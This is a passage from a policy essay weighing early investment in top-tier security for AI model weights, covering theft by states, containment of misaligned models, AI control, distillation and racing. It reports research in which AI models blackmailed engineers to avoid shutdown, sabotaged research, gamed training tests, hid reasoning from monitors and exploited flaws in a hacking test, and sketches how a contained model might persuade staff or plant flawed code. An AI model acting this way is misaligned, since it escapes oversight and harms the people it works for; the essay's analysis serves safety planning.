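If nobody can solve alignment in time, the sensible course is to stop. Anthropic wrote that in a pessimistic scenario its role would be to sound the alarm, and that in a slightly less pessimistic one its role might include helping to halt AI progress while research continued. But a developer that stops its own work can't stop a stolen copy of its model from running on a foreign state's computers. That state may not believe the warning, or may carry on because it expects others to. Security probably helps less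 here than when alignment is solvable, because a rival that can train an equally capable model doesn't need to steal one.

So theft does harm in all three cases, though for different reasons and to different degrees.

### Keeping a misaligned model in

The same defences may also have to stop a misaligned model from escaping. Thiergart and colleagues write that the protections against misaligned models "substantially overlap" with those against states. Their first draft contains no measures specifically for such models, though they expect later versions to address the threat more directly.

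The same defenses can hinder theft of the weights by a spy or by the model itself. A hardware limit on outgoing data slows the copying in either case. An isolated network and a ban on unsigned code also make both kinds of theft harder.

But a spy who wants the weights has to get a huge file out of the building, while a misaligned model can do damage without sending out anything large. It could write subtly flawed research code that a tired reviewer approves. It could also use an ordinary text connection, well within the data limit, to try to persuade an employee to help it. Thiergart warned that AI insiders may act with a degree of autonomy that security teams have never faced. Shielded walls don't prevent this kind of harm, so a developer also needs to monitor what its models do at work.

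AI control is the study of how to get useful work from a model that may be misaligned while making sabotage as difficult as possible. Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, describes control as a second layer of defence in case researchers don't solve alignment in time. Control could extend the period in which AI systems can safely help with alignment research.

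How long containment lasts depends on how hard alignment is. At level 7 of Martin's scale, models routinely defeat the people and tools supervising them, but developers can still contain them and run experiments to learn how the misalignment arises. Those experiments would be reckless outside a secure facility, so developers need one for research as well as for guarding the model. At level 8, a system can become too capable to contain or to experiment on safely. This fits Thiergart's caution that containment only buys time.

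The difficulty of alignment could also affect what a company builds. In the draft standard, the rules for a building depend on whether the company worries only about theft of weights and encryption keys, or also about sabotage, models acting on their own and theft of research ideas. A company that learned alignment was easy might plan only for theft of weights and keys, but it would have to learn this before the architects finished.

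### Which answers would change the decision?

It could be right to delay the security work if it turned out that alignment is easy and rivals already have equally good models, because a thief would then gain little. Delay could also be right if it turned out that money or people are so scarce that security work would take them from more important alignment research.

Suppose the first stage of preparation costs $1 billion. The table shows the payoff, in billions of dollars, from starting now compared with never starting. The figures are invented, but they allow for the chance that no theft happens or that the security fails.

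| How alignment turns out | Chance | Start now | Start now with money taken from alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, and the developer is well ahead | 20% | +4 | +4 |
| Easy, and rivals have equal models | 30% | −1 | −1 |
| Hard but solvable | 35% | +19 | −6 |
| Not solvable in time | 15% | +3 | +3 |
| Average | | +7.6 | −1.15 |

When the money is new, starting is better in every row except equal rivals, where the company wastes its $1 billion. (Even that overstates the case for waiting, because equal rivals would still have reasons to sabotage each other.) A perfect answer today would save the $1 billion in 30 percent of cases, so it is worth $300 million. If the company has to wait for the answer, the delay makes its protection less useful in the other three rows. Waiting is worse than starting if the delay reduces the protection's benefit by more than about 3.5 percent.

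With these payoffs, starting the security work is the better choice as long as the probability of the equal-rivals row is below about 92 percent. This assumes that the probabilities of the other three rows keep the same ratios to one another. The company therefore doesn't need to be confident that alignment is hard to justify starting.

The last column assumes that the $1 billion would otherwise pay for alignment research worth $25 billion if alignment is hard but solvable, and nothing in any other case. Under that assumption, starting now loses money on average, so the company should hold off. It would pay up to $1.25 billion to learn how hard alignment is, because it should start in two of the four rows and not in the other two.

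That column probably doesn't describe the leading developers at the first stage. People who can plan a building's power supply or negotiate with a chipmaker would rarely be studying deception in language models otherwise, and a company that spends tens of billions on data centres can pay for both kinds of work. A small developer might have to choose between them. The conflict also grows at the later stages, when an isolated network needs a second set of chips that could otherwise run alignment experiments, and the restrictions in a weight enclave slow down the people who study a model's internals.

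### What the 2026 evidence shows

Researchers learned a good deal about alignment in 2026, some of it encouraging. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Claude models that, when placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the training examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

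The researchers then trained the model on conversations quite different from the test, in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. This matched the best result from training on test-like dilemmas while using about one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better in a broader audit. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude (its statement of how the model should act) and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Some alignment training therefore carries over to situations unlike the ones it covered.

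AI systems can now do some alignment research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods worked on all ten and carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. They also outperformed the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. If alignment is hard but solvable, agents like these could shorten the time that model weights must be kept secure while the problem is being solved.

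Existing benchmarks could measure these failures. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", and a company can't tell from ten repaired failures how many others it hasn't found.

Other results were less reassuring. Kutasov and colleagues found that training directly on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. A developer that looked only at the test would have thought the problem was solved.

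Removing bad examples from the training data doesn't reliably work either. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, an informal update from Google DeepMind researchers, Engels and Nanda (2026) traced a model's blackmail in a contrived scenario largely to the older model that had written its training answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the behaviour, but deleting the prompts did not. They don't yet know exactly which features of the data pass the behaviour on.

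Axios reported that in August Anthropic raised its broad estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. This change is worrying, but it doesn't directly measure how hard alignment is, because a model can become riskier either by having worse aims or by being able to do more.

Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the results from May, in which a few carefully designed kinds of training generalized and the obvious kind didn't. Lindsey also reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra's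 written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Developers have relied on this reasoning to catch misbehaviour, so some of their evidence is getting worse as the models improve.

### Why the answer may come too late

Today's models would probably do fairly well even if alignment were very hard, so their good results are only limited evidence that alignment is easy. Hubinger considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but thinks there is little evidence against alignment being as hard as the Apollo programme.

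Hubinger's explanation is that developers have mostly faced the easy versions of the problem. As of November 2025, people could still check what a model had done by reading the record of its work, and misaligned models tended to reveal their bad intentions in what they wrote. Hubinger worried most about training models on long real-world projects, such as running a business, because this rewards them for gaining resources and influence. In early 2024, Hubinger estimated a 20 to 25 percent chance that this would become a catastrophic problem. Nearly two years later, developers had done too little of this training to find out whether it would.

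If a model would probably pass an audit even when alignment is hard, each pass is only weak evidence that alignment is easy. Suppose a company starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that alignment is easy. It audits a model that would pass 95 percent of the time if alignment is easy and 80 percent of the time if it is hard. A pass raises the chance that alignment is easy to only 54 percent. Reaching 92 percent would take about 15 independent passes, and audits of similar models by the same company are far from independent.

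A failed audit is much more informative and would cut the chance from 50 to 20 percent. But bad news about alignment is a reason to start preparing, which the company should already be doing. So only evidence that builds up slowly could justify waiting.

*How difficult is AI Alignment?*, a follow-up to the ten-level scale, describes how alignment also becomes harder to verify at higher levels. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, and that the signs of a pessimistic scenario could be "sudden and hard to spot". It concluded that developers should act as though they may be in such a scenario until they have sufficient evidence that they aren't.

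The most convincing tests of how hard alignment is would use models trained on long real-world projects, whose work people can no longer check by reading it. Those are roughly the models that SL5 is meant to protect, so a company that waited for the results before starting to build an SL5 facility would get them at about the time it needed the facility.

Researchers may be able to get some of the evidence sooner. Hubinger wants them to build deliberately misaligned models, called model organisms, and use them to study the effects of training on long projects before those effects appear in ordinary development. Such experiments could show that a problem is real and help researchers test remedies. They are less useful for showing that alignment will be easy, because a remedy that works on a flaw researchers planted may fail on one nobody knows about.

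Lindsey's team now concentrates on work likely to help immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Suppose, very optimistically, that this work showed clearly in June 2027 how hard alignment is. A company that then began the fastest plan in the earlier example, which takes 30 months, would finish in December 2029, at the end of the SL5 Task Force's target range. If the answer came in June 2028, the company would finish in December 2030.

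## What could make early investment a mistake?

Starting early gains a developer years, but that helps little if the finished protection guards the wrong thing, fails against a top state attacker or makes the AI race worse. Critics have made all three arguments. Several of their objections are to SL5 itself more than to the timing, so they would apply equally to a company that started late.

### Rivals who may not need the weights

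A state has little reason to spend a billion dollars stealing a model if it can download something nearly as good. Some developers, many of them Chinese, publish their weights for anyone to run. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best of these open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

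The true gap may be wider than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can't tune their models to questions they haven't seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide. Estimates for hacking skills fall in between. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a gap of four to seven months in 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI cautioned that this doesn't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps two closed models made in April 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months.

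Rivals can also copy a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. They said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since late 2024, often through a grey market of resold access, and that distillation was the core of their development strategy. Moonshot AI, for example, allegedly used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

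Some details look unreliable. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release it until late September. That error doesn't undermine the general accusation, but it is a reason to be careful with the more specific claims.

Distillation works only on models that outsiders can query, which excludes Anthropic's unreleased Model 2. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage adds that even if DeepSeek's R1 was partly distilled from an OpenAI model, it still scored below OpenAI's best. He expects an attacker will sometimes want the actual weights.

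Once AI does much of the research, a gap of a few months could also grow quickly. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, and its newest internal model makes its research three times as fast. The rival needs six months to build an equivalent model. In that time, the leader makes 18 months' worth of ordinary progress and the rival makes six. The gap is now 18 months of ordinary work, and the rival could skip all of it by stealing the leader's latest weights. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner plays down the possible theft of GPT-4 for a similar reason, since he thinks the weights that matter are those of a future human-level system.

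Even a rival with equally good models has a reason to attack. Thiergart argues that the incentive for sabotage rises steeply when two countries are level and AI has begun to automate research. Progress may then be so fast that a developer set back by weeks or months never catches up. A hidden fault that slowly wastes computing power could be enough to cause such a delay. A company also has to contain its own models, however good its rivals' are. In 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal hacking test got the answers by exploiting flaws in OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company.

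This is a good objection to paying for SL5 to protect models already on sale. It is much weaker for unreleased models that speed up research, which are the ones a facility planned in 2026 would hold.

### What is left if the ideas leak anyway

A spy who can't copy terabytes of model weights can still remember a training method. In RAND's study of algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways such knowledge can leak. The specialists they consulted thought human spying and careless staff were promising routes for every class of attacker, including amateurs. *America's Superintelligence Project* says the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading US lab. Outsiders can't check that claim, but a company planning for SL5 ought to allow for that possibility.

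Leaked ideas are valuable. Better methods have halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold gain each year. A rival with methods a year out of date and a fifth of the leader's chips has the equivalent of about one-fifteenth of the leader's computing power. Stealing all the newer methods would raise that to one-fifth.

Protecting ideas as strictly as weights would be far more disruptive. At the highest of the five levels that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define for ideas, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive research groups, and each group buys its equipment through separate channels. Staff face travel restrictions and do all protected work at approved sites, where they may have to live. AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different groups, so these rules could stop much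 of the work they are meant to protect. The specialists mostly agreed on how burdensome such measures were but disagreed about whether the benefits justified them.

Brundage thinks it will be too costly to protect most algorithmic secrets and would concentrate on weights. He argues that ideas become useful only when someone with enough hardware uses them to make or run a model. Many more governments and criminal groups have the chips to run a stolen model than to train one with a stolen method. Guarding the weights therefore keeps a dangerous model away from everyone who couldn't train one, and it delays those who could. It also protects some of the ideas, because weights can reveal part of how a developer made them.

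That benefit is real, but smaller than a lasting lead. A well-resourced state that steals every good idea will stay fairly close behind a company, however well the company guards its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a company might reasonably hold its weights at level 4 and its ideas at level 2. A developer that does so shouldn't tell its investors or government that SL5 for weights would keep it years ahead.

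### Whether two years of protection is possible

One objection is that SL5 won't stop the attackers it is meant to stop. In an online exchange among people who follow AI security, a supporter of strong security said that a top-priority Chinese effort to steal the weights should have an 80 to 90 percent chance of failing over two years. He considered this level of security roughly equivalent to SL5 and thought developers might need something stronger soon afterwards.

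A critic with a background in formal security work called that unattainable. He first took "top priority" to mean one of the Chinese state's three most important aims overall. The supporter explained that he meant one of its three most important cyber operations of the year, but the critic still thought two years was too much to expect for a file in constant use. He said RAND's measures left out many standard spying techniques. He also said companies would never accept the isolation and the supply-chain rules. In his experience, clients refused a high level of assurance once they heard what it required, then installed something much weaker and treated it as equivalent.

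Neither side offered a test or a record of past attacks, and RAND's own experts split in much the same way. But the supporter's target is demanding. If the risk is the same every month, an 80 to 90 percent chance of preventing theft for two years requires a monthly chance of theft of about 0.4 to 0.9 percent.

A defence could miss that target and still be useful. Suppose it has only an even chance of lasting two years. At a constant monthly risk, it has a 71 percent chance of lasting one year and an 84 percent chance of lasting six months. If a developer needs six months to finish safety work on a model before anyone else has it, that is a large improvement over a defence that a state can break in weeks. (The risk probably isn't constant. An attacker that has to start from nothing may need a year to prepare, while one that already has an agent inside may need very little time.)

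Partial protection also makes an attack more expensive. Thiergart thinks developers can at least make attacks "a lot more expensive", and Brundage hopes to make stealing a model cost much more than training one. He points out that companies already protect certain cryptographic keys that would be worth billions to a thief and that billions of people rely on for secure websites. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because such a key is small enough to stay inside one sealed device, while a large model runs across many chips at once. Brundage answers that the weights' size makes them hard to smuggle out, and that almost nobody needs direct access to them.

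Making model weights more expensive to steal works best against a state that could build its own model instead. A state that is short of chips or skills can't switch to building, even if it would be cheaper, so it may keep attacking.

If the critic is right, early preparation prevents a smaller share of the loss. In the earlier example, a $20 billion programme with a 20 percent chance of being needed was worthwhile if the loss exceeded $160 billion, assuming the programme would prevent half of that loss. If it would prevent only a tenth, the loss has to exceed $800 billion. Doubts about effectiveness are therefore a strong reason to test a small facility before paying for a large one.

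The critic's warning about weak substitutes probably matters more than the dispute over percentages. A company under pressure could skip the isolated network, approve its own building and announce it had reached SL5. It would have spent most of the money and might take more risks because it felt safe. The critic would rather prepare for the consequences of a theft, though he doubted companies would do that either, because they would have to admit their defences were likely to fail.

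### Slower research and outdated equipment

If security work slows down the company that cares most about safety, a less careful developer could take the lead. Brundage, writing in early 2025, thought no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in large language models. A company that works at 80 percent of its normal speed for a year loses 2.4 months of progress, which is most of a three-month lead. At half speed, it loses six months. Brundage considered a slowdown of that size untenable, and warned that annoyed researchers could easily move to a nearby competitor.

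Most of these drawbacks come from turning the protections on, which a company can put off while it prepares. Brundage describes a "security vs. convenience" knob that a company could turn up for its most sensitive models and leave alone for the rest. But the company's buildings and chips limit how far it can turn the knob, which is an argument for preparing them early.

Preparing for SL5 can constrain a company even if it never activates SL5, starting with its buildings. A built-in shield restricts every later change to the pipes and cables. The choice of site is also hard to reverse. A company that expects to train its largest model in one secure place will buy land and power for one huge campus, even if several smaller sites would be quicker or cheaper for ordinary training.

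The chips in a reserve cluster may also be badly out of date by the time it is activated. Security rules can make this worse. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for short hardware lifetimes with compulsory replacement at level 4, so a stock of old machines might not qualify at all.

People soon lose skills they don't use. Researchers who have never worked on the isolated network won't know which of their tools fail there, so the company needs regular drills. Two weeks a year on the secure system would take only about 4 percent of a team's time, and would keep the company able to switch to it when needed.

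Designs may go out of date along with the equipment. A new way of training across distant sites could make a single giant campus unnecessary, or someone could find a weakness in the method for limiting outgoing data. Companies can reduce this risk by waiting to buy whatever will go out of date fastest, which is the main reason to pay in stages. They can also share the cost of finding out what works. Brundage wants governments and philanthropists to pay for testing confidential computing and for open, well-documented software that lets staff use a model without being able to copy it.

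The productivity objection is therefore a serious argument against activation and the later, expensive stages of preparation, but a weak one against asking a chipmaker for a feature or leaving room for a shield in a new building.

### Would a safer lead speed up the race?

Some people who worry about AI risk oppose strong security because they think it would make developers race harder. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains why. If the loser of a race can steal the winner's model, winning brings only a brief advantage and losing does little lasting harm. Good security makes winning more valuable and losing worse, so both sides have more reason to hurry. The post calls this a plausible effect and doesn't claim that security is harmful overall. Jordan is more sceptical in *Peter Jordan's Quick takes*, and questions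 the consensus that securing the leading labs would be good, on the grounds that security makes investing and racing more attractive.

Better security makes winning more valuable, and the size of this effect depends on how likely a theft is. If a rival has an 80 percent chance of stealing the winning model, the winner keeps its advantage only 20 percent of the time. Cutting the chance of theft to 20 percent makes winning four times as valuable on average. But weak security hasn't discouraged companies much so far. They already spend tens of billions of dollars on data centres while admitting that a strong state could probably steal their models.

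Theft can also intensify a race by leaving the leader less time for safety work. Suppose a leading country needs eight months at full speed to build a decisive system from its current model. A rival with a fifth of the computing power would need about 40 months from the same starting point, but the leader can't rule out that the rival would finish in ten. If the rival steals the model, the leader can safely spend only two extra months on safety work. If the rival must first build an equivalent model, which takes at least a year, the leader can spend 14 extra months.

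Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by acting against distillation and evasion of chip export controls, and that this would also help them engage Chinese experts on AI safety. Anthropic would profit from such a policy, so its argument deserves some suspicion. A lead over China also would not slow a race between American companies that are a few months apart, and no rule requires any of them to spend the extra time on safety.

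Better security could also take away the reassurance that governments get from spying. A state that can't see its rival's best model may assume the worst and speed up its own work, much as uncertainty about enemy missiles encouraged both sides in the Cold War to build more. Some strategists also want AI projects to stay vulnerable to sabotage by other great powers, because the threat might deter a reckless bid for dominance. They think companies should focus on keeping out terrorists and criminals, and that protection against superpowers is less urgent.

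Governments could seek reassurance about a rival's models without theft. One proposal is to let a rival query the leader's models without receiving the weights, but it would be hard to prove that these are the leader's best models and that nobody has weakened them. Anthropic's prototype for checking which weights produced an answer might help with part of this, but it can't prove that the leader has no better model elsewhere. Theft is a poor form of inspection because the thief keeps a copy of the weights and can use it to build the next model.

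The racing objection is plausible but unproven. It may be strongest against a developer with no plan for using its lead. It gives little support to the most likely alternative, which is weak security now and a hurried tightening after a theft. After that, the rival has the model, the leader no longer has time to spare, and each side can see less of what the other does next.

### Secrecy and concentrated power

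Restricting a model to a few vetted people gives those people a great deal of power. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes published weights as the only way an AI can truly belong to its user, and suggests that they could one day make the difference between free citizens and corporate serfs. The post concedes that publishing the weights also gives the model to criminals. That danger is already practical. In an October 2026 case listed by Epoch AI, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

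Restricting access to a model also keeps it from some defenders. The programmer who created the Redis database, who writes as antirez, complains that maintainers of free software can't find all their own bugs if a company limits its best security model to a select group, while attackers will get similar tools anyway. He also thinks no company should be able to decide alone whether its model is safe.

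SL5 doesn't cause most of this. A company that sells access to a closed model already withholds the weights from the public, and it could sell the same access with stronger security. SL5 also doesn't prevent anyone from publishing the weights of less dangerous models.

SL5 could make outside scrutiny harder. AISI notes that some safety research needs direct access to the weights, and a foreign government's scientists may struggle to get permission to enter a weight enclave. Employees would also find it harder to warn the public. The level 4 measures for protecting ideas include company review of publications, rules for social media and compulsory reporting of personal relationships. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask for whistleblower protection as early as level 2, but a legal right to report a danger is of limited use to employees who can see only a small part of the work. Government ownership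 of the facilities, which Nevo proposes, would transfer power to the government without necessarily making that power easier to check.

Companies could admit independent inspectors instead of letting the weights out. Inspectors would need vetting, a place to work inside the enclave and approved tools for studying the model, all of which have the same long lead times as the rest of SL5. They would also need to be able to report their findings to someone other than the company's chief executive. A developer that leaves these needs out of its first plans could end up with a building that keeps out inspectors as well as spies.
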